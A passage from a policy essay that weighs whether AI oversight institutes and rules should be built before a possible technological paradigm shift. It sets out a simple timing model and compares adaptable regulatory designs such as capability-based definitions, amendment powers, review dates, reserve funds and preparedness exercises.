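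| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, officials have already done half the work, which saves two years. In the second, arguments over the old rules use up all the time the earlier work saved. As long as both periods are above zero, building earlier saves *rT* − *d* years, whatever the warning time, so it helps only if *d* is smaller than *rT*. With a delay of three years, the officials would have done better to start from nothing.

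In the third row, officials see the shift coming five years ahead, which gives them time to build everything. Bad rules could still do harm. If *d* were four years, officials with old rules would finish a year late, while those with none would finish on time.

Nobody knows the true values. The NRC's experience suggests that a full set of rules would realistically take several years to write. If Steven Byrnes is right about the next paradigm, *W* could be close to zero or even negative. The share *r* is hard even to define, because it depends on whether a reworded rule counts as carried over.

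The model also leaves a lot out. It treats protection as all or nothing, although a half-built regime could still stop some harm. It treats *W* as fixed, although an experienced institute might notice the shift sooner. A crisis might shorten *T*. The institution also has to survive until the shift. David Lewis's study of American agencies implies a roughly 62% chance of lasting a decade, which would reduce the expected saving in the first row from two years to about 1.2 if the shift came in ten years.

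The most important omission is what institutions are worth if no shift comes. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb gives an even chance that nothing as revolutionary as the transformer will arrive in the next nine years. The institutes would spend those years testing language models that can already break into company networks. That work could justify their cost even in the third row, where building early saves no time. Companies would also bear the cost of complying with rules during those years, whether or not the technology changes.

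Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust any probabilities put into such a model, because there is no good set of past cases to base them on. But governments can try to increase *r* or reduce *d* without knowing when a shift will come.

### Designs that are easier to adapt

**Purpose-based definitions** raise *r* by describing what a system can do, without naming its design. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas favours targeting capabilities because bans on techniques rarely match identifiable harms. A rule for any system able to break into a protected network would apply to the low-compute learner from its first day. Such definitions create legal uncertainty, however, because a developer may need months of testing to learn whether its system has a particular ability. Broad wording can also cover too much, as some early rules for the internet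 did.

**Powers to amend** mainly reduce *d*, because officials can replace an outdated provision without waiting for a new statute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended mechanisms for replacing a threshold's metric as well as its value. The low-compute learner would probably require a new metric.

These powers can still be slow to use. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that an American AI agency would normally have to publish new criteria for public comment, with exceptions for military matters and emergencies. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan also doubted in their Carnegie Endowment paper that a regulator could easily keep such triggers up to date. Discretion is a more serious problem, because officials who can add a new kind of system can also exempt a company that lobbies them. Parson concedes that his own proposals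 would move some power from elected politicians to experts. Courts and legislatures can limit abuse of this power, but doing so takes time.

Expiry dates force legislators to look at old rules again, but they can also let useful ones lapse. In July 2023, Congress failed to renew a programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. Inspectors lost their authority overnight, although the chemicals were as dangerous as before.

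A review date is safer because the rules stay in force while officials reconsider them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for adaptability to countries where specific technical advances can also trigger a review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes a similar idea from aviation, where a standard for software tools defines which changes need fresh approval and requires the applicant to prove that a change doesn't need it. A compute rule could require a review whenever a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matched the best models trained with 10^26 FLOP. Such reviews take up staff time, and legislators can ignore the results.

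A general mandate lets an institute turn to a new technology without asking permission. Caputo thinks Britain avoided many problems of technological change by building expertise and relationships before making binding rules. He expects UK AISI's approach to stay useful after a shift, though many new developers could overwhelm it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) suggests keeping the institute separate from any future regulator, which would let testers start on a new architecture while the regulator was still amending its rules. But a minister can narrow a general mandate just as easily as an institute can widen it, as happened in 2025 when Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit.

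**Reserve funds** would let an institute pay for robot simulators or outside experts as soon as it needed them. These funds are hard to protect in years without an emergency. The United States has had a Public Health Emergency Fund since 1983, but the fund held only about $57,000 when the Zika virus arrived in 2016. A reserve of experts could help too. LawAI, Bullock's institute, has published a report on bringing technical talent into government during AI emergencies. Most of those experts would probably work for AI companies, so officials would need to resolve conflicts of interest and arrange security clearances beforehand.

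**Exercises** cost less than most of these measures and could replace some of the guesses in the model with measurements. An institute could give its testers an unfamiliar robot controller and count the weeks until they produced a useful result. It could also ask lawyers which powers applied and how long it would take to change the rest. Testers would have less time for current models, and the results would help only if someone acted on them. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It revealed confusion over who was in charge and a shortage of money, and officials had fixed little of this when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.
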